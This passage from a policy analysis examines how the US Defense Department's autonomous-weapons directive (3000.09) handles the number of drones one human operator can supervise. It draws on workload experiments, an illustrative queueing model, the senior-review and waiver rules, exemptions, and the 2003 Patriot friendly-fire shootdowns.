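More help from the software was not always better. One version highlighted periods when the operator would be busy and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that those users were not effectively controlling even the four they had.

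The percentages are rough because each version had only three people, and Cummings and Mitchell warned against generalizing from them. They always used four drones, so the capacity figures come from the formula, not from observing people handle more drones. They also measured delays, not wrongful attacks. But the finding about attention matters for the directive because a veto button lets an operator intervene only if the operator notices in time that there is something to veto.

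Whether researchers find a limit can also depend on what they measure. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, Carretta, Warfield and Patzek gave people 4, 8 or 16 simulated munitions that search a wide area for ground targets. The share of targets hit did not depend on the number of munitions, but people found and attacked targets less efficiently as the number rose. An official who looked only at hits would see no reason to stop at 16, though the loss of efficiency might justify stopping earlier. Neither measure shows how well people judged whether a target was the right one.

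The Tomahawk and four-drone experiments are about twenty years old, and modern drones can do much more without help, so the experiments' numbers are a poor guide to a limit today. The kinds of delay they found are likely to remain relevant for longer, because better software doesn't increase people's capacity for attention.

### An illustrative queue

This example uses invented figures to show how much depends on numbers that the directive leaves out. Each drone raises an alert every 10 minutes on average, perhaps because it has found a possible target. The operator needs 45 seconds on average to deal with an alert, and has 90 seconds from the alert before the damage becomes unacceptable.

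Alerts arrive at random, and the operator takes them one at a time in order of arrival. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones. This is an M/M/1 queue, the standard simple model of one cashier serving one line of customers. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a model that also treats drone supervision as a flow of tasks through a system.

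With N drones, alerts arrive at a rate of λ = N/10 per minute. The operator can handle μ = 4/3 per minute. Three results follow from the standard theory:

- The operator is busy for a share λ/μ of the time, which is 7.5% per drone.
- The average time from an alert until the operator has dealt with it is 1/(μ − λ) minutes.
- The share of alerts that take longer than 90 seconds is e^(−1.5(μ − λ)).

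| Drones | Operator busy | Average response | Alerts handled too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 53 seconds | 18% |
| 3 | 23% | 58 seconds | 21% |
| 6 | 45% | 82 seconds | 33% |
| 7 | 53% | 95 seconds | 39% |
| 9 | 68% | 2 minutes 18 seconds | 52% |
| 10 | 75% | 3 minutes | 61% |
| 13 | 98% | 30 minutes | 95% |

Suppose an official has to turn "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" into a maximum number of drones. If the official allows operators to be busy at most 70% of the time, the maximum is nine. If the average response time must be at most 90 seconds, it is six. If operators may miss the deadline for at most 20% of alerts, it is two.

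All three are reasonable ways to write the rule, but the largest answer is more than four times the smallest. With nine drones, the operator is free almost a third of the time yet responds too late to more than half the alerts, because random alerts come in bunches and the free time falls between the bunches.

Small changes in the facts also greatly change how many drones an operator may handle. If better software cuts the average handling time from 45 seconds to 30, the 20% rule allows nine drones instead of two. If handling takes exactly 45 seconds every time, the same rule allows seven, because no case takes unusually long. A stricter rule that lets operators miss only 10% of deadlines allows no drones, because even an operator with nothing else to do would miss 13.5%, since some alerts take more than 90 seconds to handle. Hiring more operators cannot reduce that percentage, so the department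 would have to improve the interface or slow the weapon down.

The model exaggerates the delays near the bottom of the table because it assumes that a drone keeps raising new alerts while an old one waits. Two other assumptions make its delays too short. One is that the operator notices every alert immediately, which people in the experiments often failed to do. The other is that alerts are independent, but in a battle several drones may meet the enemy together. When two alerts arrive at the same moment, the operator finishes the second after 90 seconds on average, even with nothing else in the queue.

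Forty drones would raise four alerts a minute. An operator would have to handle each one in under 15 seconds on average to keep the queue from growing indefinitely. On these figures, the intervention standard would clearly rule out that plan. But the service could reply that its drones raise an alert only once every five hours, and the directive doesn't specify how often they must.

### Can testers supply the numbers?

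A defender of the directive could argue that testers should supply the missing numbers. The 2023 edition authorizes officials to set detailed standards. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that aren't AI, which presumably include the console. The under secretary's duties also cover "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", a phrase not in the 2012 edition.

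Much of this reply is right. Testers can measure how often drones raise alerts, how long operators take to handle them, and how many deadlines operators miss with four, eight or sixteen drones. If operators handle 300 alerts in a row without missing a deadline, testers can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. Six drones that each raise an alert every ten minutes produce 300 alerts in a little over eight hours. Showing that operators miss fewer than one deadline in 10,000 would take much longer, because it requires about 30,000 alerts without a miss, or more than 800 hours with the same six drones.

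The results would depend on the conditions of the test. Cummings and Mitchell ran their simulation several times faster than real time, fitting a strike that normally takes hours into 30 minutes. This hides the effects of a long, dull shift. They point out that people lose track of a situation when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. Short, busy tests could therefore lead testers to approve more drones than an operator can manage in the sixth hour of a shift.

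The number of drones an operator can supervise may also change after the test. If a software update makes the drones raise twice as many alerts, an operator can supervise only half as many at the same utilization. Someone has to notice this, and it is uncertain whether anyone will. When the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

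Better testing could solve these problems, but it could not supply every missing number. A tester can find that an operator with six drones responds too late to a third of the alerts. Whether a third is acceptable is a policy decision that depends on what happens when a response is late, how much the mission matters, and how much risk to bystanders the department will accept.

The directive's clause on minimum thresholds covers only the machine's performance, and it is part of a duty to oversee research priorities, which has no deadline. Neither edition of the directive requires any official to decide what share of interventions may come too late. Without that decision, a service that wants nine drones per operator can adopt the 70% rule, and its testers can truthfully report that the weapon passed.

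## What the senior review examines and what it can miss

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two stages, as well as a pass from the service's own testers. The officials could reject a plan that gives each operator nine drones, but whether they would notice the number depends on what the service sends them and what the directive requires them to check.

### From the service to the three officials

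The secretary of the military department developing a weapon submits it for review. The commander of Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies do the same for their own weapons. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, the request goes to the under secretary of defense for policy. Under the 2012 edition, services had to submit weapons to all three officials who had to approve them, but no single office was responsible for receiving requests. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that people didn't necessarily know whom to talk to or how to start.

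The first senior review comes before "formal development". For a major program, that begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering the weapon for production. For smaller programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Research, prototypes and experiments come earlier, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that the directive does not limit them. A service can therefore experiment with twenty drones per operator without a senior review. That is reasonable, since the service needs experiments to learn what an operator can handle. But by the time senior officials first review the weapon, the service may already have designed the console around a particular number of drones per operator.

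Three officials decide at that point: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment decides in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. All three have to approve, so any one of them can stop the weapon.

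After a refusal, the directive's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." The text sets no deadline for a decision and describes no appeal. It neither provides for nor forbids a second attempt, so a service refused for planning twenty drones per operator could presumably return with a plan for ten. The text also doesn't mention conditional approval, but officials who can refuse a weapon can presumably also approve it on the condition that each operator controls at most four drones, which would set a staffing floor for that weapon only.

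The three officials will probably rely heavily on a file that other people assemble. The 2023 edition created the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group to prepare it. Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense at the time that the group would "essentially put the paper package together" and that the senior reviewers would still make the decision. A service can also ask the group what problems the reviewers might raise and whether its weapon needs a review at all, since some classes are exempt.

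Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the group's value "depends a lot on who ends up sitting" on it, according to Breaking Defense. Its members represent the under secretaries who take part in the reviews, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational test and evaluation, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including J8 (force structure, resources and assessment). The under secretary for personnel and readiness has no seat, even though the directive makes that office responsible for policy on training people to use these weapons. J1, the Joint Staff's directorate for manpower and personnel, has no seat either.

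J8 is perhaps the member most likely to ask how many operators a weapon needs, because somebody has to fit them into the force and pay for them. But a resources office may well prefer the plan with fewer people. The testing office could bring data on how operators coped in trials, although Arms Control Today reported in mid-2026 that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The missing offices may not matter much if the group consults them anyway. Any member can ask who will be at the console, but the directive does not require any of them to.

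### The seven findings at each stage

The three officials must "verify" seven findings before formal development and seven before fielding. The directive's 2012 version required them to "ensure" five before formal development and six before fielding. The table below groups the 2023 findings by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding | Could crew numbers enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
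| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes" | A demonstration has shown that capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, methods and training allow that judgment, and careful, lawful use | Yes, at both stages |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps within the intended limits, or else stops or obtains operator input | No separate finding | Barely, because a weapon without a free operator may simply stop |
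| Risks to non-targets | The design and the concept of employment together account for these risks | No separate finding | Yes, before development |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safety and security measures are in place, and a monitoring regime looks for changes, including changes in "use" | Indirectly, through human error |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly | Only if testers use a realistic crew |
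| Training | No separate finding | Operators and commanders have training and methods for understanding the weapon's autonomy, and use them | No, because it concerns knowledge, not time |
| Interface | No separate finding | Trained operators can understand the display and switch functions on and off | Weakly |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will follow them | Indirectly, through the principle on "judgment and care" |
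| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete | Only if lawful use depends on the operator |

Reviewers could first raise the question of staffing when they examine the "planning and employment processes." Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, an annotated copy of the new text, explains that how people use a weapon can affect its safety and even its lawfulness, so reviewers should consider it in the context of an intended use. If the service's plan gives each operator four drones, the officials have to decide whether the design lets that operator exercise judgment over four. But the directive doesn't require the plan to state a number, and a plan that says only "Operators will supervise the drones from a ground station" still describes a process. A careful official would send that plan back and ask how many operators and drones it involves,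 but a hurried one might not.

The finding on non-targets covers the weapon's design and concept of employment in combination, including "other relevant processes or measures". Whether crew numbers matter here depends on what the service relies on to protect bystanders. Suppose a drone hunts for missile launchers near a busy road. If a programmed boundary keeps the drone away from the road, the operator's workload hardly affects the risk to traffic. But if the service expects the operator to call off an attack when a bus comes past, the operator must have time to do so, and officials cannot assess that precaution without knowing how many drones each operator supervises.

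The review before fielding has no direct equivalent of this finding. A service could propose four drones per operator at the first review, raise the number to twenty during development, and never have to show specifically that the new arrangement accounts for the risk to the bus. The officials could still consider this risk under the finding on human judgment, which applies at both reviews.

The number of drones per operator would be hardest to leave out at the demonstration before fielding, because somebody has to sit at the console and some number of drones has to be running. The 2012 text required only that interfaces, methods and training "have demonstrated the capability to allow" appropriate judgment, whereas the 2023 text says that they "have been demonstrated to allow" it, which is a little firmer. But a demonstration with four drones shows only that the arrangement works with four,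 and the directive does not require a trial with the largest number that a unit might later use.

The reviewers' own habits will matter too. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, says that the reviews use "a simple checklist" drawn from existing rules. In one of his examples, a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (drones that fly alongside a piloted jet) hunts enemy bombers by itself. In his view, the commander exercises human judgment by authorizing the mission, and he expects testing to have shown that the aircraft can identify bombers accurately. He doesn't mention how many aircraft each person would supervise. For an autonomous tank, he expects "a large degree of human oversight", because a tank could meet many different circumstances and targets. An official who shared his views would probably examine the tank's crew plan closely and pay little attention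 to the aircraft's. That difference is defensible if the bombers are easy to identify and nobody else is in the area.

Clearer criteria may also make the services less likely to submit more than the review requires. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a nonprofit in Washington, thought the new procedure was meant to give "a green light" to commanders and project managers, who now know which criteria they have to meet. A program manager who knows that the officials must verify seven findings has little reason to address workload as well.

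### From four drones to twenty

Suppose the officials approve a drone system after a demonstration in which one operator supervised four drones. A year later, a short-staffed unit gives each operator twenty. The software, mission, terrain, targets and enemy are unchanged.

With the invented figures from the queue example, four drones keep an operator busy 30% of the time. Twenty would take 150% of the operator's time, so unanswered alerts would pile up for as long as the fight lasted. Does the unit need a new approval to go from four drones to twenty?

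Under the directive, a variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if a substantial change puts it "outside the scope of what was previously approved". The change must be to the system's algorithms, its intended missions, operational environments or targets, or the countermeasures the department expects from adversaries, a list that does not include the operator ratio.

The 2012 edition had no such list, and Scharre calls the list "a particularly consequential addition". Human Rights Watch suggested that it could answer an old criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The unit's twenty drones raise a similar problem because the military changes how it uses a machine after the decision that was supposed to cover it, although in this case the machine itself stays the same.

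The unit can make several good arguments from the text. Its drones have not changed, so there is no "variant" or "modified version" to review. The words "outside the scope" grammatically limit the five listed triggers, by indicating how large a change in algorithms or targets has to be, and do not add a sixth. The drafters could have added crewing when they wrote the list in 2023, since the idea of one person supervising many drones was already decades old. Requiring review would also be impractical, because operator ratios change whenever someone falls sick or a drone crashes, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't hold a review each time.

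Someone who thinks the unit needs a new approval can answer most of this. Only substantial changes count, so going from four drones to five would not trigger a review. Under the directive, a variant loses its coverage "if" one of the five things changes, but the wording doesn't rule out losing it for other reasons. The weapons needing approval also "include" modified versions of this kind, which leaves room for others. The test in the flow chart is whether the system is "not substantially different from what was previously approved", with no mention of the five triggers.

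The department counts personnel as part of a weapon system, so a unit that goes from four drones per operator to twenty has removed four of every five operators from the system. This also weakens the claim that these are the same drones.

The best argument for a new review, though, is that the officials based their finding on a demonstration, which showed that the interface, methods and training allow human judgment. If each operator controlled four drones in that demonstration, nobody has verified that the same interface, methods and training allow human judgment when each operator controls twenty.

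On the text alone, the unit probably has the better case that it needs no new review. The five triggers are specific, and the word "include" is weak support for an unwritten duty. The elevator argument is much stronger if the approval papers contain a number. If they specify four drones per operator, then twenty is plainly outside what the officials approved, and commanders have a separate duty to use a weapon consistently with its approval. But if the papers give no number, the unit can plausibly claim that the approval covers any number.

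The unit could also set off one of the five triggers unintentionally. Twenty drones under one operator may be useful for a different job, such as flooding an enemy's air defenses, and using them that way could count as a change in the intended mission. If the unit uses them for the same job as before, this trigger doesn't apply.

The list also has the perverse effect of making a new review more likely when a service reaches twenty drones per operator responsibly than when it does so carelessly. A service that wanted to make twenty drones manageable would probably improve their software so that each drone raised an alert every 50 minutes instead of every 10. The operator would then be busy 30% of the time, as with the original four. But this would change the system's algorithms, and if the change was substantial enough, the service would need the three officials to review the weapon again.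 A unit that kept the old software and overloaded its operators would have changed nothing on the list.

Someone has to start a new review, even if it is legally necessary. The flow chart begins when a service proposes a weapon for formal development or fielding, and a unit does neither when it reassigns its operators. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs approval only when a service or agency asks.

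The department would most likely notice a jump from four drones per operator to twenty through its monitoring regime. Before fielding, the three officials must verify that a regime exists to "identify and address" changes that could contribute to failures, including changes in "use". Since the directive lists human error as a cause of failure, the jump should count. Whoever runs the monitoring could address it by asking for a new review or telling the unit to go back to four. The directive also doesn't rule out adding an hour of training and leaving the ratio at twenty.

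### What a waiver removes

If the deputy secretary of defense waives the senior review because of urgent military need, the service must still design the weapon to allow appropriate human judgment, but the three officials no longer have to verify that it does. They do not have to look at the employment plan, the concept of employment or the demonstration, where they might have noticed the operator ratio.

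The 2012 edition allowed waivers of the senior review "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 edition contains no such exception, but the department probably still cannot field an autonomous weapon that no lawyer has examined. A separate clause requires the military departments to ensure legal reviews of the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they acquire or modify. The waiver does not cover that clause, because it applies only to the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires the approvals. The change does allow the deputy secretary to waive the senior officials' check that the legal review is complete. The 2012 edition had the same separate duty, so its exception was a second layer of protection, which the 2023 edition removes.

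Another change makes waivers easier to request. Under the 2012 text, the two under secretaries "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could request one. The 2023 text lists three under secretaries "or" the vice chairman. Scharre points out that any one of the approving authorities can now, in theory, make the request without the others' agreement. If the need is urgent, an official who expects a colleague to refuse a weapon over its crew plan could therefore ask the deputy secretary for a waiver instead.

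Urgent need and overloaded operators are likely to occur together. A war that suddenly called for thousands of drones would be a good reason for a waiver, but it would also leave the military with many drones and few trained people. A unit under attack will sometimes be safer with twenty badly supervised drones than with none. But the directive sets no time limit on a waiver, so a ratio that the deputy secretary accepted in an emergency could stay in place after the emergency ended. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* now requires the secretary of defense to inform Congress's defense committees of each waiver, including its expected duration, within 30 days.

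### What the public knows about actual reviews

The only clear figure the Pentagon has publicly given for the number of weapons required to go through the review is zero. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first edition, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that require a review, or the department had granted waivers to those that did.

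The more innocent explanation is plausible. The review exempts ship-defense guns and similar systems, and it does not apply to laboratory work or field experiments. According to the same article, even the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were still experimental in 2023, including the collaborative combat aircraft and the Navy's uncrewed ship, Sea Hunter. Still, the spokesperson's statement does not rule out waivers.

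Officials have said much less since the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch reported that five days after the revision took effect, an official told civil society groups he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a senior Pentagon expert told a conference in August 2023 that the department had "started that process" under the new text, and that the subject was "not unclassified". When DefenseScoop asked whether any autonomous weapon had been through the review, a spokesperson had nothing to add about systems that had completed it or were still in it.

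The expert's remark suggests that some reviewing had begun by August 2023, but it doesn't show how many weapons were involved or how the reviewing ended. In the same period the department launched Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who started it, said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, so its size doesn't indicate the number of reviews either.

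As of March 2026, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or had already done so, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three months later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about specific weapons in the review process. Congress is entitled to more information than the public, since a law requires annual lists of the weapons that the department has approved, rejected, exempted by waiver or still has under review. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, DefenseScoop (2024) noted.

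Nobody outside the government can therefore say how many weapons the officials have approved or refused, or whether they have ever objected to an operator ratio. A published list of approved weapons would answer only some of these questions. To settle the case of the twenty drones, an outsider would also need to know what is written about the crew in the approval papers.

It is reasonable to keep that detail secret, because an enemy who knew that each operator supervised twenty drones could send out decoys to raise more alerts than one person can handle. That reason does not apply to the total number of reviews, approvals and waivers, which would reveal nothing about any particular weapon. The department was willing to give such a total in 2019, and when its officials refused to do so in 2023, they gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason.

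## Weapons that need no senior review

The military can field four kinds of weapon without review by the three officials. Three of them keep operating when the operator is too busy to respond.

| Exempt weapons | The operator's part | If the operator is too busy |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Selects each target or target group | The weapon attacks nothing new |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them | Can stop an attack | The weapon keeps firing |
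| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Can stop an attack | The weapon keeps firing |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment, such as jammers | None required after activation | The weapon keeps working |

The directive's sentence on human judgment applies to all of these weapons, as do its requirements on testing, training, interfaces and legal review. But no senior official verifies that the military service has met them. The weapons go through the ordinary acquisition process instead.

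In the 2023 edition, the Department of Defense added a call for its acquisition rules to require a written finding that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to a box that services have to check, and thinks it will help prevent weapons that need review from missing it. But the finding only has to show that an exemption applies, and no exemption depends on how many weapons each operator will have, so a service could complete the form correctly without mentioning that number.

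### One selection, many targets

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easy to defend. It covers ordinary homing missiles, which armed forces have used for decades, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not sensibly review every one. It also seems to protect against overload, since a person must choose the target before the weapon can attack.

That choice can take very little thought. The 2012 edition defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. The 2023 edition defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which sounds less demanding, although the drafters may not have intended a change in meaning. Neither definition specifies how much the operator must know or how long they must look.

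The definition allows an operator to select a whole group at once, and this can be done carefully. An operator who studies a column of twelve tanks for two minutes may judge it better than one who glances at each tank for ten seconds. Selecting a group becomes a problem when the group is mixed, for example if the ninth vehicle is an ambulance.

The directive doesn't limit the number of selections per hour or the number of targets in a group. Even with a required minimum of 30 seconds per selection, one person who selected ten vehicles at a time could authorize attacks on 1,200 vehicles an hour, an average of three seconds for each.

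The 2012 edition used the term "specific target group" without defining it, which according to Scharre caused considerable confusion. He considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. But the definition doesn't set a maximum size for a group or specify how long a selection stays valid.

Tan gives an example of the second gap. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks that letting the drones search for the individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection, even if the drones stayed within the area they were sent to search. At 30 kilometers an hour, a tank could be 10 kilometers away after 20 minutes, somewhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers. That circle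 may also contain other tanks, and vehicles that a drone could misidentify as tanks.

The answer greatly affects the operator's workload. If the original selection still holds, the operator finished the job at launch and can move on to another swarm. If it has lapsed, the operator has to select each tank again as the drones find it. That turns one decision into twelve, several of which may be needed at once. A strict reading of "group" would therefore limit how many drones an operator could use effectively. It still wouldn't set a minimum of staff or attention, because the operator could make the twelve decisions in twelve seconds.

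A weapon can also be semi-autonomous only because its users choose to operate it that way. The Altius, a drone made by the US defense company Anduril, can find and track targets and coordinate with other drones. The company describes teams of such systems "under the command of a single human operator". Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each engagement, so Tan concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one.

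Under the 2023 edition, a weapon with any mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously loses this exemption. This is a useful safeguard because an overloaded operator would have an obvious reason to switch to such a mode. The directive's flow chart is a little looser, since its test is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. A service could argue that its drone has the necessary software but that nobody intends to use it. This argument probably fails under the text of the exemption if the console offers the mode to operators, but the outcome is less clear if the capability is present and a setting keeps it off.

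### When the radio link fails

The 2012 edition required the services to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications with the operator degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage new targets by itself. It could still attack a target that an authorized operator had already selected.

The 2023 edition does not contain this rule, but the change may be smaller than it looks. A drone designed to find and attack targets by itself when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption covers it. The 2012 edition would also have required review, because the drone fails the condition on communications.

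The old rule governed how the drone had to behave, so it covered malfunctions more clearly than the new test, which concerns what the drone's designers and users intend. Suppose a software fault makes a drone choose new targets whenever someone jams its radio, though nobody intended it to. In 2012 that drone would have broken a specific design rule. Now the service would have to rely on the general duty to minimize failures, whose listed causes include jamming and degraded communications. That duty is weaker than a flat ban on choosing new targets because it requires only an acceptable level of risk.

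Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, shows what the 2012 rule would have allowed. According to Tan, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then adjust their flight paths and strike even after losing the signal. Losing the signal would not have mattered under the rule because the operators had already selected the target groups.

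A drone that needs an operator to select its targets receives no signal when the operator is jammed or busy, and it cannot distinguish between the two. Jamming and busy operators both push militaries toward drones that need less input. CSIS calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. It counts three to six people behind a typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander, and argues that software is the only way to reduce those numbers. Letting drones choose their own targets to solve the jamming problem would also solve the staffing problem, which is a good reason to keep asking for a review of such drones.

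### Defending people from fast attacks

The second exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles with people in them. They may engage only "materiel targets", and only for local defense against attacks that are "time-critical" or numerous enough to overwhelm the defense.

The case for this exemption is mostly about speed. An antiship missile that appears 25 kilometers away and flies at 300 meters per second arrives in 83 seconds. If twelve arrive together and a sailor needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, approving all twelve takes three minutes. Most of the missiles would hit the ship before the sailor could approve shots at them, so requiring a human decision for each shot would mean accepting the deaths of the crew.

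Defenders of the exemption can add that navies and armies have long experience with such weapons, and that local defense keeps the weapons near what they protect. These are good reasons not to require individual approvals, but they don't show that one person can safely supervise many such weapons.

The 2012 edition at least kept people near the weapon. It exempted only the defense of manned installations and "onboard" defense of manned platforms. The 2023 edition also exempts networked defense, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the base or ship it protects. Scharre explains that the old arrangement gave people physical control over the weapon, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

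That was never a minimum staffing requirement, since the people nearby could have had unrelated jobs, such as cooking. But it did put some limit on how thinly the department could spread its operators without senior review. Under the current text, one person in a distant control room might supervise guns that defend ten bases. That person could manage on most days, when at most one base is under attack. But an attack on all ten at once would overload the supervisor when the guns were most needed.

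Some officers have believed that the policy is stricter than this. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes him and says he was "simply wrong". His mistake was on the side of caution, but a practice based on a misreading can end as soon as someone reads the policy correctly.

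Limiting targets to "materiel" also protects fewer people than it may seem to, because the word means equipment, including equipment with people inside. Scharre lists aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two friendly-fire cases from the invasion of Iraq show how supervision of such a weapon can fail. Both involved the Patriot, a US Army air-defense system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. A tactical control officer at a console in the battery's control station is responsible for its engagements, and an assistant helps operate the system. A tactical director at the battalion's headquarters coordinates several batteries. The software classifies what the radar detects and can recommend an engagement or, in automatic mode, carry one out.

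On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were under attack. They checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none, and fired in self-defense.

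The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The software's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad because they were based on weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a good picture of the wider air situation. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The board estimated that they had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

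The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that the launchers were on standby and could not fire. The tactical director saw the apparent threat and ordered them made ready. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. By this account, people were at their posts and gave an order that led directly to the launch, but none of them decided to shoot at that target.

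The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, published a summary of its findings in January 2005. It judged that Patriot had done well against its main threat, succeeding or probably succeeding in all nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. This supports the argument from speed. But the coalition also flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged. With so many friendly flights in view of so many batteries, even a very unlikely error was liable to happen eventually.

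The board found weaknesses in the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, the sharing of information between air-defense units, and how Patriot operated. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust it. This suited the heavy missile attacks that the designers had expected, but not a sky with many friendly aircraft and few missiles. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

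John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the human role in the shootdowns for the Army and returned to the subject in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argued that designers had automated the system piece by piece without enough thought about what was left for people to do. Operators had to watch a usually correct machine for long periods and then recognize within moments that it was wrong, which people do badly. He also criticized training built on routine drills, which taught crews to follow the system's procedures but gave them little of the expertise needed to overrule it.

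These deaths don't quite make the case for more operators. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one battery, one apparent threat and about a minute, twice the time that a 30-second workload floor would have given them. But they lacked information and had no good reason to doubt the software. A rule about crew numbers or decision time would probably not have saved the Tornado unless it also dealt with those problems. Still, a supervisor with ten batteries would have had the same poor information and less time to question it.

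A senior review might have helped with some of this. Officials who asked how the Army planned to use the weapon could have noticed that its automatic operation was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. They could hardly have foreseen that a particular battery would be missing its communications equipment. But if the Army proposed a new Patriot today for the local defense of a base against missile attack, the exemption would mean the three officials did not have to review it.

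### Defending uncrewed vehicles

The 2023 edition added the exemption for supervised autonomous weapons that defend "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". Before then, according to Scharre, putting such a weapon on an uncrewed ship required senior approval. He also notes that the new exemption omits the words "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", which limit the exemption for crewed sites and platforms.

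The need for speed is a weaker justification for the exemption when a small boat takes ten minutes to approach an uncrewed ship, because there is time to ask a person whether the boat is hostile or a fishing crew with engine trouble. The weapon may still engage the boat without this check if a supervisor can intervene, because a boat is materiel. Delay also puts less at risk on an uncrewed ship, where the navy could lose only a machine, than on a crewed one, where people could die.

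The case for exempting weapons on uncrewed ships has some merit, but it supports an exemption with the same limits as the older one and doesn't explain why the newer one should be wider. Uncrewed ships can be expensive and carry secret equipment, and an enemy who knew they would be slow to fire could capture them. It would also be odd to make a navy get three senior officials' approval for a gun on an uncrewed ship when the same gun needs no such approval on a crewed one.

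The missing words could matter most for a large fleet. If one person supervises twenty uncrewed vessels, each with its own defensive gun, no senior official checks whether that person can intervene in time for all twenty. And since the exemption isn't limited to local defense, a service might try to read "defending" as covering attacks on any distant radar or launcher that could threaten its drones. That reading would be strained if destroying those targets were the real mission, but the older exemption rules it out much more clearly.

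### Jamming and other non-lethal force

The fourth exemption allows the fewest operators per weapon. It covers weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, which don't even have to be operator-supervised. Once someone has activated an automatic jammer, it may select which enemy radars or radio links to disrupt, and one person could be responsible for a hundred jammers.

The 2012 edition gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. The word "some" mattered because that edition's glossary counted anti-radiation weapons as electronic attack, and a missile that destroys a radar station is kinetic. The 2023 edition dropped the example but kept the conditions.

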